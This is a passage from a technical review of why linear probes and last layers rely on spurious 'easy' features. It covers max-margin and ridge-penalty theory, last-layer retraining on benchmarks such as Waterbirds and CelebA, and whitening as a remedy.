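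A rough calculation shows why the shortcut can win. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a squared length of 1 to give every sample a margin of 1. One that uses only the shortcut needs just 1/B² for the agreeing samples, but gives every conflict sample a margin of −1. Raising this to +1 requires adding 2 to the margin. If d is large, the noise in different samples is nearly perpendicular and has a squared length of about d, so each conflict sample can be corrected at a cost of about 4/d. With k conflict samples, the total is roughly

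1/B² + 4k/d.

For d = 300, B = 10 and k = 10, this is about 0.14, much less than 1. The calculation ignores the small effect that memorising one sample has on the margins of others.

Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin score than the core feature does when four conditions hold. The number of training samples n must be large, fewer than a tenth of the samples may be conflict samples, d must exceed a constant times k log(3n), and B must exceed a constant times √(d/k). None of these conditions requires more input dimensions than samples, so the effect doesn't depend on overparameterization.

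In their simulation with B = 10, a linear model with 300 inputs was trained on 1,000 samples, about 100 of which were conflict samples. It fitted the training set perfectly. On new samples, its accuracy was about 90% when the features agreed and about 30% when they conflicted. Because the noise is normally distributed, these figures imply that the shortcut contributed somewhat more than twice as much to the score as the core feature. The rough calculation gives a total of about 1.3, so a classifier that used only the shortcut would not be the shortest solution, and the trained model did use both features.

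The same reasoning suggests that more data should help. If the number of activations stays fixed and the share of conflict samples stays constant, k grows with the training set and memorising becomes harder, so Puli's conditions eventually fail. Adding data without conflict samples would not have this effect.

Puli and colleagues also prove that, with fewer inputs than samples, the only classifier that gives all training samples the same margin uses just the core feature. The shortcut produces large margins on agreeing samples and small ones on conflict samples, which the max-margin objective allows as long as the smallest margin is at least 1. Holstege and colleagues connect this to their own result that fitting a max-margin classifier after whitening amounts to minimising the average squared margin under the same constraint, which penalises margins larger than necessary.

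### The penalty that ordinary test loss selects

Researchers usually choose the weight penalty strength that works best on held-out data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed how this practice affects a linear regression in which the label depends only on the core part of the input and noise. The spurious part is correlated with the core part but adds no information about the label once the core part is known.

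The learned spurious correlation is measured by the covariance between the model's output on a modified input and the label of the original input. The modified input keeps the original's spurious part but takes its core part from an unrelated sample. For example, a truck might replace the boat in a picture with a blue background. If the model ignores the background, this covariance is zero.

Without a penalty, the learned spurious correlation is zero on average if the data determine a unique solution. As the penalty increases from zero, the test loss on data like the training data first falls and then rises. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where the learned spurious correlation is positive and increasing. So after the penalty is tuned on ordinary held-out data, weakening it slightly would reduce the spurious correlation. The proof assumes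 that the inputs follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, that the coordinates of the core part are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that there are many more samples than input dimensions.

The example with two activations can illustrate this if the label is now exactly h, and e agrees with it with probability p. Solving the ridge equations again gives

cₑ/cₕ = rτ / (1 + τ/9 − r²).

With no penalty, the ratio is zero and the probe uses only the hard feature. With a penalty of 1, the ratio is 0.19 at p = 0.6, 1.7 at p = 0.9 and 6.5 at p = 0.99. It passes 1 at p = 5/6, and above that value this probe gets every conflict sample wrong, even though the hard feature always equals the label.

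A very strong penalty shrinks all the model's outputs towards zero, which makes the spurious correlation, as Bombari and Mondelli measure it, small again. This wouldn't help a classifier, which uses only the sign of the score. In the example, as the penalty grows, the ratio approaches 9r (7.2 at p = 0.9), so the probe still follows the easy feature.

Stronger penalties don't always increase reliance on the spurious feature, though. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger penalties reduced the worst-group error of overparameterized models trained on reweighted data. A penalty discourages both memorising individual conflict samples and using low-variance features, and in their models the first effect seems to have mattered more. The best penalty may therefore depend on why a probe relies on the easy feature.

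Bombari and Mondelli also derive an upper bound on the learned spurious correlation from the covariance of the data. The bound increases with the largest variance of the spurious part along any direction and decreases as more of the spurious part's variation becomes independent of the core part. For two features with values ±1 and a correlation of α, the independent share of the variation is 1 − α², which goes to zero as conflict samples disappear. When the researchers partly whitened the backgrounds in pictures of boats and trucks, so that no direction dominated, the learned spurious correlation fell as predicted.

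A model trained without an explicit penalty may still behave as if it had one. Bombari and Mondelli prove that regression on a very wide random layer gives almost the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs, with an effective penalty that depends on the layer's nonlinearity. With tanh units, 400 dimensions in each part of the input and 2,000 samples, the effective penalty was about 0.05, and the model learned a clear spurious correlation. With a nearly linear activation, the penalty was about 0.005 and the spurious correlation was close to zero. This is another reason the wide random layers in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments could have increased reliance on the background, although those experiments used logistic regression and reweighted groups.

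### Why some linear models show almost no bias

Hermann and colleagues seem to contradict much of this. Their linear models, unlike their nonlinear networks, were "relatively unbiased" even when one feature was much larger than the other. They also prove a theorem about wide linear networks and conclude from it that availability does not affect these networks.

The theorem is weaker than that conclusion. It assumes that the variation within each class is close to zero, so that each class shrinks to a single point. Under this assumption, the linear network learns the function

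f(x) = ½⟨Aμ, x⟩ / ‖Aμ‖²,

where A is the diagonal matrix of the amplifications a₁ and a₂, and μ contains the distances of the features' class averages from the midpoint. The input is x = Az, where z contains the original feature values. Substituting this gives

⟨Aμ, Az⟩ = a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂.

The learned function therefore weights feature i by aᵢ²μᵢ. If two features are equally predictive and one is three times as large, the larger one gets nine times the weight, as in the example with p = 1. If it is 64 times as large, it gets 4,096 times the weight. Under the theorem's assumptions, the linear network strongly favours the more available feature.

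The theorem instead measures how the network's function changes when the class averages in one part of its formula are rescaled. Hermann and colleagues compare the rescaled function with the original and take derivatives of their similarity with respect to the scaling factors. For a linear network, the formula contains only one basic function, ⟨Aμ, x⟩, which they keep fixed, so rescaling the averages only multiplies the whole function by a number. Because they normalise the functions before comparing them, the similarity stays at exactly 1 and all the derivatives are zero. Recomputing the basic function for the rescaled data would have changed the balance between the features.

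Zero sensitivity also can't mean that the network is unaffected by differences in availability if sensitivity measures reliance, as Hermann and colleagues intend. Both features have zero sensitivity, so the network would then rely on neither, but f clearly depends on both.

The experimental result doesn't depend on this theorem and is easier to reconcile with the rest of the theory. The synthetic classes overlap, so no linear classifier can separate them and the fit doesn't converge to a max-margin solution. With enough data, unpenalised least squares gives the optimal boundary for classes like these, whatever the scale of each feature.

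The model also had ample data, with 3,200 training samples to estimate what were effectively two weights. The inputs had 100 dimensions, but they were sums of just two feature vectors, so they all lay in a plane. Unlike the models of Sagawa and Puli, this model had no noise dimensions in which to memorise the exceptions.

Convergence is less certain. Training ran for 100 passes through the data in batches of 64, or about 5,000 steps. A shortcut 64 times as large as the core feature also limits the step size, because steps that are too large make training unstable. In a plain linear regression on equally predictive features, about half of the initial error along the slowest direction would remain after 5,000 steps, even with the largest stable step size. At an amplification of 32, about 7% would remain, and at 16 or less, practically none, so some bias should appear at the largest amplifications.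 These figures are only a guide, because the linear models in the experiments had hidden layers without a nonlinearity, which changes the speed of learning. A small remaining bias would be compatible with "relatively unbiased".

Overlapping classes and ample data thus explain most of the difference, and sufficient training probably explains the rest. A direct test would repeat the experiment with linear models and change one condition at a time, by moving the classes apart, adding noise dimensions or stopping training earlier. According to the theory, each change should increase the bias towards the larger feature.

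Many probes are trained under conditions more like those of Sagawa and Puli. For example, the training data for the concept probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues were always separable. It is less clear whether the data for the bit-string classifiers of Lampinen and colleagues were. Their representation had only 64 activations, and when p is 0.9, both features contradict the label on 1% of samples. Unless the training set was small, a linear probe probably couldn't have fitted all the labels, so the max-margin argument wouldn't explain its preference for the easy feature at such values of p.

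## Benchmark studies: the hard feature is present but given too little weight

Researchers can't set a feature's size or complexity in photographs and text as they can in a bit string, so they use a handful of datasets whose samples are labelled for one known spurious feature. Most of these studies look at a network's own last layer, which is a linear classifier on the representation beneath it, like a probe, but is trained together with the rest of the network. Freezing the network and fitting a new last layer removes that difference.

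### The datasets and their rare groups

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used all four datasets in this table. (Their text attaches the Waterbirds sizes to the wrong groups. Landbirds are the majority.)

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water in the background | Landbirds: 3,498 on land, 184 on water. Waterbirds: 1,057 on water, 56 on land |
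| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | Not blond: 44% women, 41% men. Blond: 14% women, 1% men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither | A negation word such as "never" in the second sentence | Contradiction: 11,158 with negation, 57,498 without. Entailment: 1,521 and 67,376. Neutral: 1,992 and 66,630 |
| Dominoes | The lower of two stacked pictures | A handwritten 0 or 1 in the upper picture | The digit matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of images |

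The spurious features differ a lot in how well they predict the label. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. In CelebA, the rule "women are blond and men are not" is right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Gender is still a useful shortcut because only about one man in 42 is blond, so a classifier that never labels a man blond is rarely wrong about men. Only 7% of the MultiNLI pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, but 76% of those are contradictions. Waterbirds and Dominoes are therefore closest to the case where both features predict the label well.

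### Core features that survive at 0% accuracy

Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on images like Dominoes ignored the vehicle completely, but they examined only the networks' outputs. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined the representation. They trained a 20-layer ResNet from random weights on three versions of Dominoes, in which the lower picture was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the digit on top always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three. They then froze the network and trained a logistic regression on its representation, using data in which all four combinations of top and bottom pictures were equally common. On the 7s and 9s, the logistic regression's worst-group accuracy was about 99%.

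Some of this decoding would have been possible without any training on the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on the upper digits alone and decoded the lower pictures from those networks. Accuracy was 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, networks trained on whole images did no better than this baseline on the clothes and vehicles, so there is no sign that they had learned anything about the core feature in those two versions. When the digit was wrong in 1% or 5% of the training images, however, decoding was better than the baseline on all three versions and almost as good as from a network trained on the lower pictures alone.

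A second experiment varied the correlation more finely. It used a small convolutional network and five classes, each a pair of digits with a usual colour.

| Training images in the usual colour | Worst-group accuracy, original last layer | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

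A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%. At a correlation of 95%, the new last layer therefore recovered 51 of the 54 points lost. At 100%, it recovered all but 17 of the points lost, which was most of the loss, and changing the balanced linear fit was unlikely to recover all of the rest.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this decoding test into a method, deep feature reweighting. It works as follows:

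1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data. No group labels are necessary at this stage.
2. Throw away the last layer and compute the frozen representation of each sample in a separate validation set that has group labels.
3. Keep every sample from the smallest group and randomly discard samples from the others until all groups are the same size.
4. Rescale each activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This kind of penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
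5. Repeat the fit ten times with different random subsets and average the weights.

The only setting to choose is the penalty strength. They fitted the classifier on half of the validation set, chose the strength that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refitted on the whole validation set.

The benchmarks used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet as the base network for images and BERT for text. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), the strongest earlier method, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group, and requires group labels for all the training data.

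| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary → new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |

The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature helps predict the label.

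Most surprisingly, replacing the last layer worked even for networks trained without the rare groups. These networks had a worst-group accuracy of 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Fitting a new last layer to a balanced set that included the rare groups raised it to 89.9% and 89.0%. On CelebA, refitting on images already used to train the network gave only 80.7%. Presumably a network that has already fitted the few blond men in its training data represents them differently from new ones, which makes them poor examples for fitting a classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the last layer on held-out data.

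Only the last layer's weights changed between the second and third columns of the table. With the same representation, the old weights scored 74.9% on Waterbirds and the new ones scored 92.9%. This is the check described earlier for whether a feature is missing or the classifier gives it too little weight, and here too little weight accounts for most of the errors. In another test on Waterbirds, a network that scored 73.8% in its worst group on ordinary pictures scored 93.7% when the same birds were shown on plain grey. The network's output for a picture was also roughly its output for the bird alone plus its output for the background alone, much like cₑe + cₕh in the example with two activations, and the background's contribution was too large.

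Retraining the last layer helped much less with texture. On pictures whose shape and texture indicate different classes, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chooses the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Most of the gain from full training must therefore come from changes to the layers below.

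### Does the new layer help, or the new data?

Deep feature reweighting changes two things at once by training a new last layer separately from the network and on balanced data. Some earlier work reported gains even when the new data were unbalanced, which would suggest that something goes wrong when the last layer trains jointly with the rest of the network. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the ratio of minority to majority samples in each stage from 1:20 to 1:1 while keeping the amount of data constant.

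Retraining the last layer was clearly better than ordinary training only when the new layer's data were better balanced than the network's, and it was worse when they were less balanced. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio. The correlation between the two was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments. The earlier gains had more ordinary explanations. On Waterbirds, for example, the held-out images came from the validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced. Automatic feature reweighting, another method, gives more weight to samples that the original network gets wrong. These come disproportionately from the rare groups, so this also balances the data, without group labels.

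People usually train probes on whatever data they have. Hill's results suggest that if those data are as unbalanced as the network's own training data, the probe will be about as unreliable as the layer it replaces.

Hill and colleagues had expected a different explanation, that retraining moved the last layer towards the max-margin classifier. But the layer still hadn't reached that classifier after ten times the usual number of training steps, and a group's smallest margin didn't predict accuracy on that group well. Last layers trained by ordinary gradient descent may therefore never get near the limit described by the max-margin theorems, and the effects of limited training time are probably more relevant to them. This might not apply to probes fitted with a solver that runs to convergence.

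### Group-robust training mostly changes the weights

If the fault is mainly in the last layer, methods that train the whole network to be robust may only be fixing that layer, with more computation than necessary. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying deep feature reweighting to networks trained with and without such methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After the last layers were refitted, it was 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. Across six image and text datasets, none of the robust methods kept an advantage of more than one or two points after the refit. Refitting also didn't improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images where the test data came from later years, so their last layers were already close to the best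 available.

The same comparison shows that, on CelebA, a weight penalty made the original last layer rely less on gender without improving the representation. The network trained without a penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about five points below the best, but it had the highest once each network was given a new last layer. A stronger penalty also helped in the overparameterized models of Sagawa and colleagues, but the opposite happens in the ridge example with two activations.

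A better base network did improve the representation. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that worst-group accuracy after the refit rose almost linearly with ordinary accuracy. With a large ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, they reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

Chest X-rays were an exception, as a new last layer was often no better than the old one. The label was whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and most positive images showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that the network was already weighting its features well.

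### When training harms the core feature

In Waterbirds and Dominoes, the core feature almost always predicts the label correctly, while the spurious one fails on a few percent of samples, so a network can reduce its training loss by learning the core feature too. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) studied the case where the core feature is also unreliable, for instance because people mislabelled some samples.

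They analysed a two-layer linear network. In its training data, the label equals a core signal plus noise of variance η_c², and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance η_s². The best prediction gives the core feature a share of

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²),

and the spurious feature the rest. If the core noise has four times the variance of the spurious noise, α is 0.2. Suppose the network has a single activation to store its result in, so that it stores 0.2 parts core and 0.8 parts spurious. Once the correlation is gone, a new probe can't separate the two. It can only scale the mixture up to recover the core signal, which scales up the spurious noise as well. Ye and colleagues prove that if η_c is smaller than η_s, the error after refitting approaches at most 1 + η_c²/η_s² times the lowest possible error as training continues. If η_c is larger, it stays above the lowest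 possible error, and the excess can grow with the same ratio.

They then flipped labels in Waterbirds so that the bird contradicted the label in up to 10% of images, while the background contradicted it in a constant 5%. They compared a balanced probe on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with one on the same network after training on these images. Training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with no flipped labels but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% flipped. It already lowered accuracy at 6%, where the background had just become the better predictor. On Dominoes, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. On CelebA, training still helped by half a point at the highest noise level.

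The core feature is represented less well when its predictivity, in the sense used for the bit strings, is lower than the spurious feature's. That fits Hermann and Lampinen's networks, where the parity had a predictivity of only 0.9 and was close to absent whenever the network wasn't using it. This dependence on predictivity also limits how far the results of Kirichenko and colleagues extend, because real labels are often noisy.

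The remedy that Ye and colleagues propose is to freeze some of the pretrained representation's leading principal components before training the rest of the network. At 10% noise this gave 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. But a probe on principal components of the pretrained network alone, with no further training, got 93.1%. (These accuracies are for two groups defined by background only, so they aren't comparable with the four-group figures above.)

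### Features that share an activation

Retraining could also fall short because the core and spurious features are mixed within single activations. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for this in photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch on the nearby skin. After retraining, 96% of the last layer's weights were zero. Most activations that responded mainly to patches were gone, but some of those that remained responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one.

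This evidence comes from heat maps of a few images, which Le and colleagues caution may be inaccurate. The accuracies are more informative. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, which Le and colleagues report as the worst-group result. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, so these became the new worst group. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, a gain of about 13 points rather than the 21 implied by the reported result.

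Balancing the known groups can also introduce a new shortcut. Because no malignant lesion had a patch, the researchers had to add patches digitally to some of the images in the balanced set. A classifier fitted to those images could learn that edited patches mean cancer and real ones don't. After retraining, accuracy on images with a patch was 98.6% for malignant lesions and 95.8% for benign ones, in both cases higher than without a patch. This is what such a rule would produce, but it doesn't prove that the classifier uses one.

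### Probes on networks that never saw the benchmark

In the studies so far, the network itself had usually trained on the spurious correlation, but many probes use a general-purpose network that hasn't. Izmailov and colleagues tested such probes on networks that had not been trained on the benchmark. On Waterbirds, a balanced probe on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. One on a large ConvNeXt reached 94%, almost the same as after further training of that network (94.3%). Many of the Waterbirds species were also classes in the ConvNeXt's pretraining data. On CelebA, the best such probe reached 88.3%.

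A frozen network protects a probe from shortcuts much less when the training data are unbalanced. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tests CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, on UrbanCars, where the label is the type of car and the background and a second object are both shortcuts. A linear classifier on the frozen representation had an overall accuracy of 83.9%, but only 38.7% in the worst group defined by the label and both shortcuts. Adding a linear transformation before the classifier raised worst-group accuracy to 83.9%. A linear transformation followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier on the original representation, so the ordinary fit had missed a much better set of weights.

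Better results are possible on Waterbirds without group labels. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for automatic feature reweighting with a CLIP network, when the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images. If the background matched in every image, the method would have no mismatched images to emphasise.

### Background noise in sound recordings

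Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) ran a similar test on sound in *SpurAudio*. They mixed recordings of events such as coughing with backgrounds such as a vacuum cleaner, keeping the background 8 decibels quieter, and discarded the mixtures that human annotators rated poorly. A classifier gets one or five labelled clips per class, with each class paired with particular backgrounds. It then classifies new clips in which the pairing is either the same or different.

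The table shows how a linear classifier did on four large frozen audio networks.

| Frozen network | Accuracy with same pairing, five clips | Drop with changed pairing, five clips | Drop with changed pairing, one clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 95.5% | 8.5 points | 3.5 points |
| AST | 95.8% | 7.6 points | 3.3 points |
| AudioMAE | 93.2% | 12.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 93.8% | 9.4 points | 6.1 points |

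The drop is larger with five clips than with one. Extra examples with the same backgrounds make the background look like a more reliable clue, so more data of this kind doesn't help. In tests with smaller networks, accuracy on clips with no background was higher than with changed backgrounds but lower than with the same backgrounds. The classifiers must have been using the backgrounds, because clips without them should have been the easiest if the backgrounds had only interfered.

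Abu Ayoub and colleagues argue that background noise mostly shortens a clip's representation vector and hardly changes its direction, so classifiers that ignore length are more robust. Their supporting measurements come from small convolutional networks. On the four large networks, a classifier that ignores length by using the angle between vectors had drops of 8.7 to 12.2 points, no better than the linear classifier. A method that spreads labels among neighbouring test clips had drops of only 1.5 to 2.6 points. It uses the unlabelled test clips as a group, which an ordinary probe doesn't do, and that may matter more than ignoring length.

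Abu Ayoub and colleagues also fitted classifiers to different layers of the small networks. With five clips, the drop for a linear classifier on a four-layer network was 4.9 points at the first layer, 10.0 at the second, 10.4 at the third and 12.7 at the end. In a 12-layer ResNet it was between 5.4 and 6.3 points at three intermediate stages and 10.8 at the end. They conclude that the network encodes the spurious correlation from its first layer. A simpler reading is that the first layer passes on most of the sound, including the background, and the classifier learns the correlation from its five clips. A comparison with untrained networks would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, probing an earlier layer brought no real benefit, because accuracy on the changed pairing was lower there too.

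### Is the background really easier than the bird?

It is doubtful that the background in Waterbirds is easier to learn than the bird, though studies of these benchmarks often treat the spurious feature as the easy one. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on the reverse task, with the background as the label and the bird as the spurious feature. These networks relied too much on the bird, and their worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, close to the 73.8% on the original task.

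When the training data has no exceptions, the bird and background tasks have identical training labels. In this setting, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the bird was the correct answer and 36.1% when the background was. Since there are only two possible answers, if both networks behaved alike, they followed the bird on about 38% of the pictures in one conflict group and 64% in the other, so neither feature dominated.

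Birds and backgrounds thus seem about equally easy for a pretrained ResNet-50, yet it still gives too much weight to whichever one is spurious. The skews described by Nagarajan and colleagues would explain this without simplicity bias, since they can leave weight on a spurious feature that has no advantage in size or simplicity. By contrast, a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and a new last layer raised it only to 53.9%. Without pretraining, then, the bird was poorly represented as well as given too little weight.

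In Dominoes the digit is clearly simpler than a car or a truck, but in the natural datasets neither feature is simpler by design. Decoding accuracy also doesn't measure how much of the representation's variance each feature explains, so these results can't show whether the last layer gave the core feature too little weight because that feature had low variance.

The evidence also rests on a few heavily reused datasets, and researchers often choose a method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on the validation set. One of these datasets, Waterbirds, has known labelling errors and only 56 training images in its smallest group. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using it as the main test of how well a network learns features, because a network that has never trained on it can already perform very well.

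## Trials of remedies that do not need balanced data

Fitting a new last layer on balanced data works well, but it requires samples labelled for the spurious feature, and it doesn't show why the original weights were poor. Other remedies change something more specific, such as the variance of directions in the representation, the influence of particular samples, or the activations the classifier receives. If one of these changes makes a probe rely less on the easy feature, that is evidence about what caused the reliance.

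### Equalising the variances

Whitening rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction, without changing the samples or labels. Holstege and colleagues estimate the covariance matrix from the training samples, fit the logistic regression on the whitened coordinates, and apply the same transformation to the test samples. They don't need labels for the spurious feature, or even to know that there is one. Standardization is simpler and divides each activation by its standard deviation. It leaves correlations between activations in place, so some directions can still vary much more than others. If 100 standardized activations all carry exactly the easy feature, the direction in which they move together has a variance of 100.

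The covariance matrix is hard to estimate when there are about as many activations as samples. Some eigenvalues of the sample covariance are then close to zero even though the true variance in those directions is not, and dividing by their square roots greatly inflates directions that may contain only noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a nonlinear shrinkage estimator by Ledoit and Wolf, which keeps the eigenvectors and corrects each eigenvalue separately.

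Penalising the whitened weights in effect penalises the variance of the probe's score. That variance depends on how much each feature contributes to the score, so a feature carried by a large activation no longer incurs a smaller penalty for the same contribution. In ridge regression, a penalty of τ then divides every weight of the unpenalised solution by 1 + τ, which leaves their ratio unchanged. In the earlier example with activations (3e, h), suppose that the label is exactly h and that e agrees with it 90% of the time. With a penalty of 1 and no whitening, e contributes 1.7 times as much as h. After whitening, e contributes nothing, even if it agrees with the label 99% of the time.

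When the easy and hard features agree on every training sample, whitening changes nothing because the data vary along only one direction. Even at 99% agreement, the two features differ on only about ten of 1,000 samples, so the estimated variance in the direction that separates them is rough.

### A synthetic test and a theorem

Holstege and colleagues first tested whitening on 1,000 artificial samples. One coordinate, the core feature, is the label (±1) plus a little noise. Another is a spurious attribute that agrees with the label 90% of the time, plus the same amount of noise, with the sum multiplied by 5. The remaining coordinates are noise. The test samples have the same features, but the attribute is independent of the label.

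Ordinary logistic regression did worse as the number of noise coordinates increased. With enough noise coordinates, it could classify most samples by the spurious feature and memorise the 100 or so exceptions, as in the simulations of Sagawa and Puli. After whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect in every group when there were fewer noise coordinates than samples, and still much higher than without whitening when there were more.

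The main theorem covers the case with more noise coordinates than samples. As both numbers grow in a fixed ratio, the whitened max-margin classifier's weights on the core and spurious features approach those of an unpenalised least-squares regression on these two features alone. Enlarging the spurious feature by a factor of 5 then has no effect, because its weight shrinks by the same factor.

With the test's settings, the theorem's formula gives contributions of 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the spurious one. If the attribute agreed with the label 99% of the time, the contributions would be 0.83 and 0.16, and as agreement approaches 100%, both approach 0.50. So whitening removes the advantage of size, but the preference for the core feature comes from the conflict samples and fades as they disappear.

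The theorem also shows why the covariance estimate matters. The weights on the noise coordinates add random variation to the score of a new sample. The standard deviation of this variation is about 0.1, which is harmless, when there are twice as many noise coordinates as samples. It rises to about 1, as large as the core feature's contribution, when there are only 1% more noise coordinates than samples. Consistent with this, whitening without shrinkage performed poorly in the simulations when the numbers of noise coordinates and samples were equal.

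### Whitening on the benchmarks

For the benchmark tests, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA and a BERT model on MultiNLI, then fitted probes to the frozen representations. They weighted the classes equally but used no group labels, even to choose the penalty. In their version of Waterbirds, the validation set has the same correlation between bird type and background as the training set, with only 13 of its 254 waterbirds on land, whereas the standard validation set has balanced backgrounds.

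On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and 23.6 over standardization. It also gave a statistically significant gain on CelebA but no significant change on MultiNLI. Results were similar with two newer networks, DINO for images and DeBERTa for text, except that standardization did about as well as whitening on CelebA. Shrinkage made no significant difference on any of the three datasets.

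To see why whitening helped, Holstege and colleagues expressed each probe's weights in the original activation space and computed the Rayleigh quotient, the variance of the probe's score divided by the squared length of its weights. This quotient is high when the weights point in high-variance directions. Without preprocessing, the probes favoured these directions, but after whitening they used directions with much lower variance. Together with the gain on Waterbirds, this is good evidence that high variance contributes to a real probe's reliance on the background.

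The standardization result is harder to explain. The two differences on Waterbirds imply that standardization lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points compared with no preprocessing, even though Holstege and colleagues report that it also moved probes towards lower-variance directions, though less than whitening did. If variance were the only cause, standardization should have raised accuracy slightly, so it must also matter which low-variance directions a probe uses.

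On MultiNLI, whitening moved the probe to lower-variance directions without making it more robust. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in their sense, and that a classifier may need them. The word "not" often changes whether one sentence follows from another. The amount of data is a less likely explanation. The training set has about 206,000 sentence pairs for BERT's 768 activations, so a weak penalty may be enough, and whitening does not change an unpenalised fit that has a unique solution. However, the drop in the Rayleigh quotient shows that the solution did change.

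Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the spurious feature is the one with high variance. If the core feature has more variance, whitening removes an advantage that was helping the probe. In the single-object ResNets of Lampinen and colleagues, for instance, shape explained more variance than colour, so whitening might make a probe rely more on colour, the easier feature. Whitening also doesn't address the other causes of reliance that Nagarajan and colleagues identified.

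### The cost to ordinary accuracy

High-variance directions are often useful. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, showed that whitening can reduce accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data. They consider models trained by gradient descent whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. Such a model's predictions depend on the inputs only through the dot products between samples, which measure their similarity. If there are at least as many dimensions as samples, whitening makes all the samples perpendicular to each other, which removes this information. The model then can't generalise at all if the whitening was computed from the training and test samples together. If it was computed from the training samples alone, the model can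 still interpolate between them.

In one experiment that resembles a probe, they fitted linear models to the 512 outputs of an untrained convolutional network that took small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset as input. They stopped training when the validation error was lowest. The models trained on whitened data learned faster, but their best test accuracy was always lower. For small fully connected networks trained on the pixels, a 20% gap remained even with about ten times as many samples as dimensions.

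In a linear least-squares model with more samples than dimensions, whitening can harm predictions only if training stops early. Gradient descent normally learns high-variance directions first, so if those contain the signal and the others contain mostly noise, training can stop before the model fits the noise. Whitening removes this advantage because the model then learns all directions at the same speed. A model trained to convergence would make the same predictions with or without whitening.

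Holstege and colleagues argue that the information whitening removes also biases classifiers toward simple features, so losing it can help when conditions change. The two results are compatible, since Wadia and colleagues tested on data like the training data, while the benchmark tests measured worst-group accuracy and an average that counts every group equally. Both measures rose on Waterbirds, but neither measures accuracy on the training mix of groups. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations and Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so there are only about two samples per dimension, a ratio at which Wadia and colleagues would expect whitening to substantially reduce accuracy on data like the training data.

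Partial whitening may do less harm than full whitening. Wadia and colleagues found that second-order optimisation, which has effects similar to whitening, did less harm when it was regularised. At an intermediate setting, it gave a lower test loss than gradient descent.

### Changing how much each sample counts

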